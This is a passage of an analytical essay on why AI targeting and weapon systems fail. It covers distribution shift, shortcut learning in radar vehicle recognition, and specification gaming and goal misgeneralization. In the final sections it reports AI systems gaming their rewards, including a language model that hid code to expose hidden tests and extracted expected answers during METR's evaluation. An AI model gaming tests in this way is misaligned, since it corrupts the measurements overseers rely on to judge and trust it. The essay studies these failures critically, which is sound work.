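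The odds implied by the seeker's score are wrong by the same factor. Suppose that on the range, nine in ten vehicles with a score of 0.9 were military, or odds of 9 to 1. On the road the odds are 9 to 49, so only about 16 per cent of vehicles with that score are military. Kuntz wants commanders to be able to raise the confidence that a targeting algorithm must reach, for instance when a school party is visiting an isolated military base. On this road, a commander who wanted 90 per cent confidence that a vehicle was military would have to require a score of about 0.998, and few tests are large enough to check whether a score that high is accurate.

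Label shift is still the easiest kind to handle. The correction needs one new number, the share of military vehicles in the area, which intelligence officers can at least estimate. It also assumes that the mix of civilian vehicles is the same on the range and on the road, which people tend to forget. If the range had saloon cars and the road has tracked excavators, the rate of false flags is no longer 2 per cent, and nobody has measured the new rate.

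### When the enemy chooses the conditions

Distribution shift can occur naturally, as when winter brings snow that the training data lack. An enemy can also cause it deliberately, by looking for conditions in which the seeker fails and then creating them.

Kuntz gives an example that combines seasonal change with deliberate change. Analysts train a model to find Russian army camps, using photographs of exercises held in a forested region in winter, when the trees were bare. The invasion comes in spring, when the trees have leaves and the tanks are much better camouflaged. The leaves were easy to foresee, but the camouflage was a deliberate choice. If it is good enough to make a tank look like a thicket, an image that appears to show a thicket may now show a tank.

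In another of her examples, a missile always feints to the right just before it strikes. American analysts observe this for years and train a defensive system on it. Shortly before the war, the enemy reprograms the missile to feint left. Testing the system on held-out flights would not have revealed the problem, and training it on more flights would only have reinforced the error, because the missile feinted right in all of them.

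How well a seeker's past failure rate predicts its future one depends on why it failed. If it failed in 3 per cent of attacks last month because of fog, a commander has some reason to expect about 3 per cent in similar fog. If it failed because one tank crew discovered that a tarpaulin defeats it, next month's rate depends on how quickly other crews hear about it. Retraining the seeker to find the hidden tanks may also endanger civilians. When tanks hide under the tarpaulins that farmers put over hay trailers, the retrained seeker may start to flag the trailers.

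### A bound that nobody can compute before deployment

There is a theorem about how much worse a model can get. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that

error(D′) ≤ error(D) + ½ d(D, D′) + λ,

plus an allowance for having only finite samples. The error in use is at most the error in the training domain, plus half a distance between the two domains, plus λ, a joint-error term.

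Two models of the same type as the seeker may disagree at different rates on images from D and images from D′. The distance d is twice the largest gap between those two rates over all possible pairs of such models. Engineers can estimate d without labels, but they need images of the valley. Roughly, they train a classifier to tell the training images from the valley images, and the more easily it succeeds, the greater the distance.

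λ is the sum of the errors on D and D′ of the single model for which that sum is smallest. The proof compares the seeker with this model. The seeker's error in the valley is at most this model's error there plus the rate at which the two disagree there. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the training domain plus half of d. They can disagree on the training domain only where at least one of them is wrong.

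Nobody can compute λ before deployment because it includes an error rate in the valley. Measuring that rate takes correct labels for vehicles in the valley, in the right season, with the enemy behaving as he will on the day. Anyone with enough of those labels could measure the seeker's error directly and would not need the bound. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as the relevant case, which is a fair assumption for the film and product reviews used in early work in this field. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) marks this bound, and most of the later ones it lists, as containing a term that nobody can estimate. Five of the survey's seven hardness results are impossibility results for learners with no labels from the new domain.

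Under concept shift, all of the added error is in λ. Suppose one vehicle in ten is the army lorry from the earlier example, and a seeker passed its test without an error, but farmers now drive half of those lorries. The pictures have not changed, so the distance is zero. The two terms engineers can measure, test error and distance, are therefore both zero, yet the seeker is wrong about one vehicle in twenty. The best joint model does no better, so λ is 0.05.

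The bound gives no useful number for a modern seeker, because its allowance for finite samples grows with the flexibility of the model. With a flexibility measure of one million, which is modest for a network with a few million parameters, and 10,000 images from each domain, the allowance alone is more than 170, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The theorem is useful mainly because it helps a reviewer ask how far the images from the two domains differ and why anyone believes that the same appearance still means the same thing in both.

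### How far performance falls

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), the standard reference on natural shifts, is a benchmark of ten datasets in which the training and test data differ as they would in real use, because they come from different hospitals, cameras, regions or groups of people. A model that looked for tumours in tissue slides was 93.2 per cent accurate on slides from the hospitals that supplied its training data and 70.3 per cent accurate on slides from a new one. For recognizing animals in photographs from automatic cameras, the score (a balance of misses and false alarms, averaged over species) fell from 47.0 to 31.0 when the cameras were new. For classifying land use in satellite images, accuracy in the region where the models did worst fell from 48.6 to 32.3 per cent.

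Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to make models robust, but these mostly did no better than ordinary training. The exception was a dataset of online comments, where the best method raised accuracy on the lowest-scoring group from 56 to 70 per cent, still far below the 92 per cent average.

But WILDS includes these datasets because performance fell on them. It excludes others that had real shifts but no appreciable drop, including one on recognizing objects from cars in different places. So WILDS is good evidence that ordinary shifts can lower performance appreciably, but poor evidence of how often they do. According to WILDS, a low score in a new place may also simply mean that the place is difficult. The fairer comparison is with a model that has trained on some data from there.

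*RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch research organization TNO, trained vehicle detectors on three datasets and tested them on infrared drone images from two new ones. It measured performance by mean average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more vehicles and makes fewer false detections. The detectors scored 50.8 on a dataset with a viewpoint similar to the training data and 25.6 on one filmed from only 5 to 20 metres up. Adding real infrared images from the new datasets to the training data raised the scores by 16.7 and 26.7 points. These gains measure the effect of the shift better than the original scores do, because the low-altitude dataset remained harder even after the detectors had trained on images from it.

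The same team tried to do without real infrared images. They turned colour photographs from the new datasets into artificial infrared ones and trained on those, which recovered 9.3 and 12.8 points, about half of the loss. An army could do the same for a valley it had already photographed in colour, but the method would help less for a valley that no friendly aircraft has flown over.

Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of weather in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, a study funded by the US Army and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They trained six object detectors on 1,000 simulated aerial images of a city each. One detector's images showed clear weather, and the others' showed mainly rain, snow, fog, dust or falling leaves. They tested all six on three sets of images with mixed weather and scored them by F1, which combines the share of objects found with the share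 of detections that are right, and runs from 0 to 1. The clear-weather detector scored 0.68 on new clear-weather images and 0.31, 0.15 and 0.41 on the three mixed sets. On the worst of these, 16 per cent of its detections were right, down from 75 per cent on the clear-weather images.

The five detectors trained on bad weather did much better, scoring between 0.48 and 0.57 on two of the mixed sets, and the kind of weather made little difference. That is encouraging, since simulated dust is easy to produce. But on the remaining set all five fell to about 0.32, less than half of their scores in familiar conditions. The weather was artificial and the detectors were looking for pedestrians, vehicles, plants and buildings, so these scores can't be assumed to hold for a real seeker. However, a detector with one test score had three quite different error rates across the mixed sets, and the size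 of that spread does carry over.

Performance can fall almost to zero. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports results for a detector called RPCANet on four datasets, including one of tiny ships seen from space. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the overlap between the pixels it marked and the pixels the targets occupied was 0.608 on one dataset and 0.001 on another.

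A crew has no labels during an attack, so to notice a drop in performance they would have to judge the seeker by its own outputs. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that a family of methods that do this for radar tend to overestimate performance when conditions have shifted. The paper proposes comparing the detector's outputs with the mix of labels in the training data instead. That should help when clutter confuses the radar, but the comparison may be harder to interpret on the road in the example above, where the actual mix of vehicles has changed.

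Most of this evidence comes from civilian traffic and simulation. Labelled infrared images of military vehicles are scarce outside the armed forces, which *YOLOatr* attributes to confidentiality.

### Machine vision in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine should provide better evidence. According to Kuntz, Ukrainian soldiers first flew drones carrying small explosive charges by remote control, but Russian units jammed the link between operator and drone. The Ukrainians responded, at least in part, by giving the drone an image-recognition algorithm that could identify the target and detonate the charge at a set distance. Kuntz thinks this may have been the first use of an AI sensor-and-firing network in war, and says it often succeeded.

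She writes "often" but gives no rate of success or failure, and she doesn't say what the drones hit when they missed. An army that counts only destroyed tanks will have no record of that. How much the algorithm had to do also matters. If an operator has already marked a tank on the screen and the software only has to keep it in view for the last few seconds, a high success rate is little evidence of how well a seeker would choose its own target from everything in a rectangular area.

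A good record in Ukraine would not establish how a weapon will perform elsewhere. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe may do worse in the tropics or East Asia, even though its training data covered them. Each round of adjustment improves performance where engineers test the weapon, perhaps while worsening it elsewhere. The paper presents this as a plausible scenario, not an experimental result, but it follows a pattern familiar from civilian machine learning, and armies do tune their drones to the war they are fighting.

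### What Kuntz says the Pentagon cannot predict

In her criticism of the US Department of Defense, Kuntz distinguishes accuracy from robustness. Accuracy matters to soldiers in the field, who need to know whether an algorithm will correctly identify an enemy tank, and nothing else, in this battle on this day. Commanders and political leaders decide earlier, when D′ is still partly unknown. They need to know whether the algorithm is robust, meaning that it has worked before and will also work in a future operation whose details are not yet settled.

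Kuntz thinks the department can't answer the second question for sensitive uses such as targeting, so it can't responsibly calculate either the military effect of these weapons or their compliance with the law of war. Some individual programmes have excellent measurements, but she found no sign of department-wide ones and doesn't think current work is heading towards them. She relies on public information, so classified work could prove her partly wrong. Her conclusion still deserves attention because she wants the United States to build large networks that find and fire on targets, sometimes autonomously, and opposes new treaty prohibitions on autonomous weapons. Even so, she argues that targeting algorithms should stay out of use until the tools for predicting their errors exist.

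Many of her remedies come from business, where companies have dealt with shift (she calls it drift) for years. They measure how far incoming data differ from the training data, track the effect on accuracy, and replace the oldest data at a set rate. She also recommends combining sensors. A vehicle with the shape, metal content and heat of a Russian tank probably is one, and camouflage that hides a tank from a camera may not hide it from the other sensors.

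Retraining at the front is the remedy that raises the hardest legal question. Kuntz suggests that units in a fast-changing battle should be able to build a new dataset and train a better model on the spot. This addresses the shift directly, since the new data come from D′. But the model in the munition is then no longer the one that government lawyers reviewed, and any testing was limited to what the unit had time for. Companies face a milder version of this problem because their customers send back a steady stream of corrections, whereas a munition destroys itself and much of the evidence of what it hit.

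### What reviewers and commanders can foresee

People can foresee nearly all ordinary shifts by type. A reviewer can ask which seasons, regions, cameras and vehicles the training and test data covered, and can expect failures in conditions the data left out. Cases of concept shift are harder to list. A reviewer knows that armies sell lorries and that enemies borrow buses, but not which lorries or buses will be involved. She can foresee only that the enemy will make deliberate changes of some kind.

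How hard it is to foresee the error rate depends heavily on the kind of shift. For label shift, a commander with a decent estimate of the traffic can calculate the rate quickly. For covariate shift, someone has to test the seeker in similar conditions and count its mistakes, which is expensive but possible for snow, dust or a new camera. For concept shift, the old test results don't help, and nobody can estimate the rate until someone has checked what the vehicles are now doing. If the enemy is adapting, any measured rate soon goes out of date.

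A commander can often foresee a distribution shift, though she can rarely foresee the specific failures it will cause. Suppose the first snow is falling and she knows that no training image contained snow. She can't tell which vehicles the seeker will misidentify, or whether it will misidentify any, but she knows before launch that the error rate in the weapon's documentation was measured in other conditions. The proportionality rule still requires her to estimate the harm. She can assume a much higher error rate and check whether the attack remains acceptable, or move the search area to ground where a misidentification would hit nobody.

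## Shortcut learning and underspecification: passing the test for the wrong reason

A seeker may fail in snow because its training images included none, even if it learned well from the images it had. But a seeker can also be faulty already when it passes its test. In *shortcut learning*, the model relies on a feature, such as the mud around a tank, that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Underspecification* is a weakness of the training procedure. The procedure could produce many different models that score equally well on the tests but behave differently elsewhere, and it produces one of them more or less by chance.

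Both faults are in the model from the start but usually stay hidden until conditions change, so they are easily mistaken for distribution shift. When the shift is snow, a reviewer can compare the conditions in the training data with the conditions of use and notice the gap. With a shortcut, the same comparison may find nothing missing, because the training data and the valley both contain tanks, tractors and muddy fields and differ in how often these appear together.

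### How training picks the background

Suppose the engineers photographed their tanks on a training ground and everything else in town.

| Image | Turret | Churned earth | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: tank on the training ground | yes | yes | armoured |
| Training: another tank, same ground | yes | yes | armoured |
| Training: lorry on a road | no | no | other |
| Training: bus at a stop | no | no | other |
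| In use: tank on a motorway | yes | no | armoured |
| In use: tractor in a ploughed field | no | yes | other |

The rule "armoured if there is a turret" gets all four training images right, and so does "armoured if the earth is churned up". The loss depends only on the score and the label, so it can be equally low for both rules. A held-out test from the same collection would not distinguish between them either. In use, a weapon that applies the second rule fails to recognise the tank and attacks the tractor.

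Training may even favour the mud. Take a model with two parameters, a for the turret and b for the earth, both starting at zero. The turret covers few pixels, so let its signal be +1 when present and −1 when absent. The churned earth fills most of the picture, so let its signal be +5 or −5. The model's score rises with

a × turret + b × earth.

Each training step changes a parameter in proportion to the signal it multiplies, so b grows five times as fast as a. The earth contributes 5b, or 25a, to the sum, and the turret contributes only a. For the tractor the sum is 25a − a = 24a, well above zero, so the model labels it armoured.

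*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) examines a case where the stable feature predicts every label perfectly and the shortcut predicts only most of them. Standard training still produced a model that used the shortcut wherever it worked and memorized the exceptions. The paper's explanation is that standard training tends to select the rule that separates the classes by the widest margin, and a strong signal makes a wide margin easy to achieve. If the engineers try to correct the model by adding a few photographs of tanks on motorways, it may simply memorize those too.

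### Stars, moons and fifty networks

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) did much to popularize the term "shortcut learning", using it to group failures from many different settings. One was a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and this helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

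They also deliberately built a shortcut into a training set of 4,000 images, half showing a star and half a moon. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons in the other two. A simple three-layer network reached 100 per cent accuracy in training. On 2,000 test images with the shapes placed anywhere, it scored 51.0 per cent, about chance, because it had learned where the shapes appeared. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image and here averaged the results, scored 100 per cent on both sets.

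That design stops the network from using position, but somebody had to know that position was the problem. A score of 100 per cent doesn't prove that the second network had learned shapes. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, the moons were smaller than the stars, so a rule that counted white pixels would also have worked on the training data, and moving the shapes around would not expose it.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained a standard image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They changed only the random seed, which fixes chance elements of training such as the starting parameters. On the ordinary test the 50 copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs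 they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test predicted almost nothing about how well it handled pixelation compared with the others.

The copies lost 56 points of accuracy on average when the images were blurry, and they differed from one another by only a few points. For someone who expects blurry images, the blur is therefore a bigger concern than the differences between copies. The copies differed more in their answers to individual images. Two copies with nearly the same accuracy gave different answers for 16 per cent of the ordinary test photographs and for 51 per cent of those in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings.

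The random seed used in training can also determine how much a model depends on a shortcut, such as a gender stereotype. The same team trained copies of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are, changing only the seed. The copies all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the task, but the correlation between their judgements about professions and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

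### Radar images of armoured vehicles

Synthetic aperture radar builds images of the ground from radar echoes, even at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, researchers have used a public dataset called MSTAR to test programs that recognize vehicles in these images. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA released it in the late 1990s, and it covers ten vehicle types, including T-72 tanks, BMP-2 personnel carriers and a bulldozer. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) explains that the people who collected the data often imaged all the vehicles of one type against the same background. The radar echoes from the ground, called clutter, therefore help to identify the vehicle.

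*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured how much they help by training separate networks on whole images, on images with the vehicle blanked out, and on images with everything outside a square around the vehicle blanked out. It repeated this on ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset covering 40 types of civilian vehicle in several kinds of terrain, and tested those networks in terrain they had not trained on. The figures are percentages of vehicles identified correctly.

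| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar terrain | ATRNet-STAR, new terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1 | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Vehicle only | 98.5 | 94.7 | 30.8 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Guessing at random | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

On MSTAR, the background-only network was given just a frame 16 pixels wide around an empty square, yet it identified the vehicle correctly almost three times in four. This proves that the background contains information that identifies the vehicle, but not that the ordinary network uses it, because the two are different networks. Shaya cites more direct evidence from Belloni and colleagues, who removed the clutter from the images shown to an already trained classifier. Its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent, nearly as low as when they hid the vehicle (27 per cent). This evidence isn't conclusive either, because images of a vehicle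 against a black background were unfamiliar to the classifier, which could itself have lowered its accuracy.

The column for new terrain is better evidence. There, the networks that never saw the wider background beat the ones that did by 8 points, so the background was actively misleading. It was not the main cause of the collapse, though. Even with the vehicle alone, accuracy fell from 94.7 to 30.8 per cent. (The square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle about 45, so some ground remained in the picture.)

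Anyone who chose between these networks by their scores in familiar terrain would have picked the whole-image version, which was 2 points better there but 8 points worse in new terrain. The standard MSTAR test is also a poor basis for choosing. According to *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023), a network can fit to the clutter without losing much accuracy on that test, because the training and test images share the same backgrounds.

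These networks only sorted vehicles by type. They didn't have to tell a tank from a bus or decide whether to attack anything, so the percentages aren't error rates for a seeker.

### The tanks and the weather

A much more famous story illustrates the same point. In a common version, the US Army wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then classified another 100 photographs correctly. The Pentagon tried it and got results no better than chance. The network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

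The tank incident probably never happened. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern collected versions of the story going back to 1992 and found no primary source for any of them. The versions differ on the decade, the country, whether the tanks were real or plywood, and whether the network had learned to detect clouds, shadows or differences in film development. In *Detecting Tanks*, jefftk considered one well-known image collection as a possible origin but ruled it out because the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had already published the story in 1992, calling it a "legend".

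The most likely source of the tank story is a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled asking at a talk in Los Angeles around the early 1960s. The talk was about a network that detected tanks, and Fredkin suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern links the talk to work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a paper on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs in 1964. Their group's image processing removed absolute brightness, which would have made the error Fredkin suggested unlikely. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports.

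So a lawyer who wants an example would do better with MSTAR, which has published data, measured error rates and real military vehicles.

### Shortcuts in larger models

Gwern also argues that the legend exaggerates the danger for modern networks. Engineers now routinely even out the brightness of images and train on cropped, flipped and recoloured copies. Large networks learn from millions of pictures in many categories, and a shortcut that works for one category rarely works for the rest. When a specialist dataset is small, engineers usually use it only to adjust a network already trained on a large general one.

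The argument holds for brightness, but recent results on backgrounds are less encouraging. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that answer questions about images on 124 misleading patterns, and even the state-of-the-art models frequently relied on them. Extra training on artificial examples helped with patterns the models had not seen, but lowered overall performance somewhat. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from an audit of 194 models that match images with text. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that large vision-language models may keep using the background even when the object is absent.

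The most relevant result for weapons comes from Shaya, who repeated the MSTAR experiment with SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, and compared it with a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Both scored 99.1 per cent on whole images. With the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X scored 79.2 per cent and the other network 73.3 per cent. Pretraining on radar may teach a network a great deal about the texture of the ground, but Shaya has not tested that explanation, and this was one model with one training recipe. Radar pretraining didn't solve the problem in new terrain either, where SARATR-X scored 16.8 per cent.

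Pretraining also spreads faults. Many large general-purpose models learn from unlabelled data. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that such models are widely "right for the wrong reasons", and that these errors can pass into every task built on them. Manufacturers who adapt the same base model may therefore sell seekers with the same weakness.

### Two seekers with the same score

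Imagine a ministry with two candidate seekers. In testing, each finds 95 per cent of armoured vehicles and wrongly flags 5 of the 5,000 other objects. Seeker A's mistakes don't depend on the ground an object stands on. Seeker B wrongly flags half of the other objects that stand on churned earth, but the test contained only ten of these. The valley where the seeker will be used holds 10 armoured vehicles and 5,000 other objects. It is ploughing season, so 1,000 of the other objects stand on churned earth.

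| | Wrong flags in the test | Wrong flags in the valley | Chance that the first object flagged is not armoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker A | 5 | 5 | about 34% |
| Seeker B | 5 | 500 | about 98% |

The last column assumes that the munition meets the objects in random order. The reviewer can't tell from the test score which seeker the ministry is buying. A list of the mistakes would have helped, since seeker B's five mistakes all involved mud, but reviewers who receive only a percentage can't see that.

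The supplier may not know either. If its engineers repeat the training with a new random seed, the data, code and documentation stay the same, and the test score barely changes. But the result is a different model, and the legal review covered only the previous one, as is also the case when a model is retrained at the front.

One way to detect the problem is to train several copies of a model and see where they disagree. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that one model may get a case wrong that an equally accurate model gets right. If the engineers had trained both seekers and shown them ploughed fields, the disagreement would have been obvious. But if the copies share a shortcut, they can agree and all be wrong. Models can also reach the same decision from different evidence, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect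 in Machine Learning* (2026) treats as a separate problem.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a "crisis of justifiability" in lending, where an applicant can object that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. A dead tractor driver's family could make a similar complaint about seeker B. The complaint would probably fail in law unless the army could have known how the two seekers differed. The duty to choose the less harmful weapon wouldn't help the family, because a commander can't tell which seeker is less harmful when the two look identical on paper. This is a reason to place the duty to look for shortcuts on the people who review and buy the weapon.

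A reviewer who finds a shortcut need not reject the weapon. Bell and Wang (2024) argue in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that calling a correlation undesirable is a judgement about its use, not a description of a fixed statistical property. Human scouts also look for track marks, and in a desert without farms, seeker B's reliance on churned earth might do no harm. Because an Article 36 review considers whether a weapon's use would be prohibited in "some or all circumstances", a reviewer could approve seeker B for such places only. A 2019 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog similarly described testing and monitoring as part of how states determine what limits to impose on a weapon.

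Reviewers can foresee the types of shortcut a model might learn. Schumacher and colleagues warned about MSTAR's backgrounds in 2004 and 2005. Shaya recommends that researchers report background-only and vehicle-only results beside every accuracy figure, and a reviewer could demand the same from a supplier. Once testers have guessed a cue, they can measure how often it causes failures, for example by photographing tractors in mud and counting the errors. They can't measure the failure rate for a cue nobody has guessed, although interpretability research, which examines what a model computes internally, may reveal some of these cues.

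This failure is harder for the commander to foresee than the one in the snow, because she could see the snow falling. Over farmland in April she sees fields, tractors and tanks, all of which were in the training data. Unless someone has told her that the system relies on churned earth, she has no reason to expect 500 wrong flags instead of 5.

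## Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization: pursuing the wrong objective

A weapon can correctly recognize every object in view and still do the wrong thing if the policy that steers it learned the wrong objective. In *specification gaming*, the reward doesn't match what the engineers wanted, and the policy scores highly on it in a way they did not intend. In *goal misgeneralization*, the reward is right, but the policy learns a different goal that earns the same reward in training, and it competently pursues that goal when conditions change.

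### A test that separates them

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give a small example of the first fault. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

A simple test, given in a footnote to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), is to score the unwanted behaviour with the reward used in training. The upside-down block scores well, so that was specification gaming. A policy with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly, because the training reward gives no credit for what it is doing.

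A policy can score low because it is pursuing the wrong goal or because it has stopped working. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference with an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, the agent learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it still steered around every obstacle and followed the partner, losing points as it went.

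| Failure | Score on the written reward | Still competent? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | high | yes |
| Goal misgeneralization | low | yes |
| Loss of capability | low | no |

"Goal" is shorthand here. Shah and colleagues require only that the behaviour looks like a good solution to some task, and they do not claim that the model represents a goal or wants anything. The test is also slightly imprecise because, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, Langosco and colleagues never formally define how low a reward must be to count as low.

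### The boat that went in circles

The standard example of specification gaming comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

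The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

The learning algorithm worked as designed. The researchers could have predicted the problem, because the targets reappeared, progress earned nothing, and the penalty for crashing was too small to matter, but someone had to put those facts together. The score looked excellent and didn't reveal the fault, though anyone who watched one race would have seen it at once.

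Clark and Amodei suggested that a little human feedback might have prevented it. But human feedback can also be mistaken. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but hovered between the object and the camera, so the person judging it thought it had succeeded. An army that scores attacks from drone video would face a similar problem.

### The coin at the end of the level

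In the platform game CoinRun, the player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin worth 10 points, which is the only way to score. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place.

After the change, the agent could still jump over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In every training level, getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward, and the agent had learned to go right, which was probably easier. The reward was correct, since an agent that skipped the coin earned no reward.

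A tester who looked only at the success rate could have missed this. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an ordinary agent still got the coin in 59.1 per cent of the altered levels, but an agent that ignored the coin got it 55.5 per cent of the time by running into it. The paper suggests that the 3.6-point gap may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent might have learned to head for the wall at the end rather than to go right. To check, the researchers made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept going. Yet the part of the system that estimates future points gave its highest values just in front of the wall, so it had learned a different wrong goal from the part that chooses the agent's moves.

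The agent did far better when just 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. That is encouraging, but the fix works only if somebody knows what to vary, and the 100,000 levels already varied in almost every respect except the coin's position. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a training method meant to reduce the problem. To check that the remaining failures come from pursuing the wrong goal, the paper also scores each policy on the suspected wrong goal, which again requires someone to have guessed it.

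### Gaming in current systems

The problem persists in more capable systems than these small, game-playing networks. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. It counts a score as cheating if the model gained it by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained details of the expected answer.

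| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR trusts |

The model behaves the same way in all three rows. METR does not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. It tested under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, though METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

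Other tests confirm that the behaviour is widespread, though its rate varies greatly between models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found it in every frontier model it tested. In four pairs of open models, training the model to reason by reinforcement learning raised the rate by 32 to 170 per cent. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from 0 to 13.9 per cent across models. These are all language models working on computer tasks, so the percentages don't apply to a munition. The link with reinforcement learning is more relevant, because engineers also use it to train flight policies.

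### Paying for silent transmitters

Suppose engineers train a drone, armed with one missile, to suppress enemy air defences. The military aim is to stop the enemy's radars from guiding missiles at friendly aircraft, without excessive harm to civilians. That aim is hard to put into a simulator, so the engineers give the drone one point for each emitter silenced. They calculate the score by subtracting the number of emitters the drone's own receiver detects at the end of the flight from the number it detected at the start.

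The simulated area has 15 transmitters. Three are enemy radars, one is an airport radar, and the other 11 include phone masts and a weather radar. An electricity substation supplies a hospital and ten of the transmitters, including one enemy radar. The figures, all invented, are the average number of points each course of action earns.

| What the drone does | Original reward | Points counted from the ground | Only enemy radars count |
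|---|---|---|---|
| Fires at an enemy radar, which often moves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fires at the airport radar, which never moves | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Fires at the substation | 8 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Flies behind a ridge and hears nothing | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Under the original reward, training pushes the policy towards hiding behind the ridge. The engineers notice that the drone keeps returning without having fired its missile, so they change the reward to use a count of transmitters made from listening posts on the ground. The highest-scoring action is then to black out the town. They correct the reward again so that only enemy radars earn points. The policy still ranks the substation above a radar, by 0.8 to 0.5, because the substation does not move.

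A substation that powers an enemy radar may be a lawful target, but the attacker would have to weigh the military advantage of striking it against the harm to a hospital that relies on the same substation. The reward has no term for that harm, so someone has to think of adding one and decide how many points it is worth. If the simulator doesn't model the electricity supply, this fault won't appear in training, and no one will be prompted to add the term.

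Goal misgeneralization could send a missile to the same airport even with a perfect reward. Suppose training rewards only hits on enemy radars and deducts heavily for civilian harm. In the simulator, the enemy's radar is always the strongest transmitter in the area, so a policy that fires at the strongest signal earns full points. In service, the strongest signal comes from the airport, and the policy fires at it. The anti-radiation missiles that Wood discusses make the same mistake, but their users know the targeting rule because an engineer wrote it. Users may not know the rule that a policy learned in training.

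An investigator could tell specification gaming from goal misgeneralization by replaying the flight and scoring it with the reward used to train the drone. Firing a missile at the airport radar earns an average of 0.9 points under the first drone's original reward, so that drone was gaming its specification. The same shot loses points under the perfect reward used for the second drone, so that drone had learned the wrong goal. Rewriting the reward would not help the second drone, which would have to be trained in a simulator that includes airports with strong radar signals.

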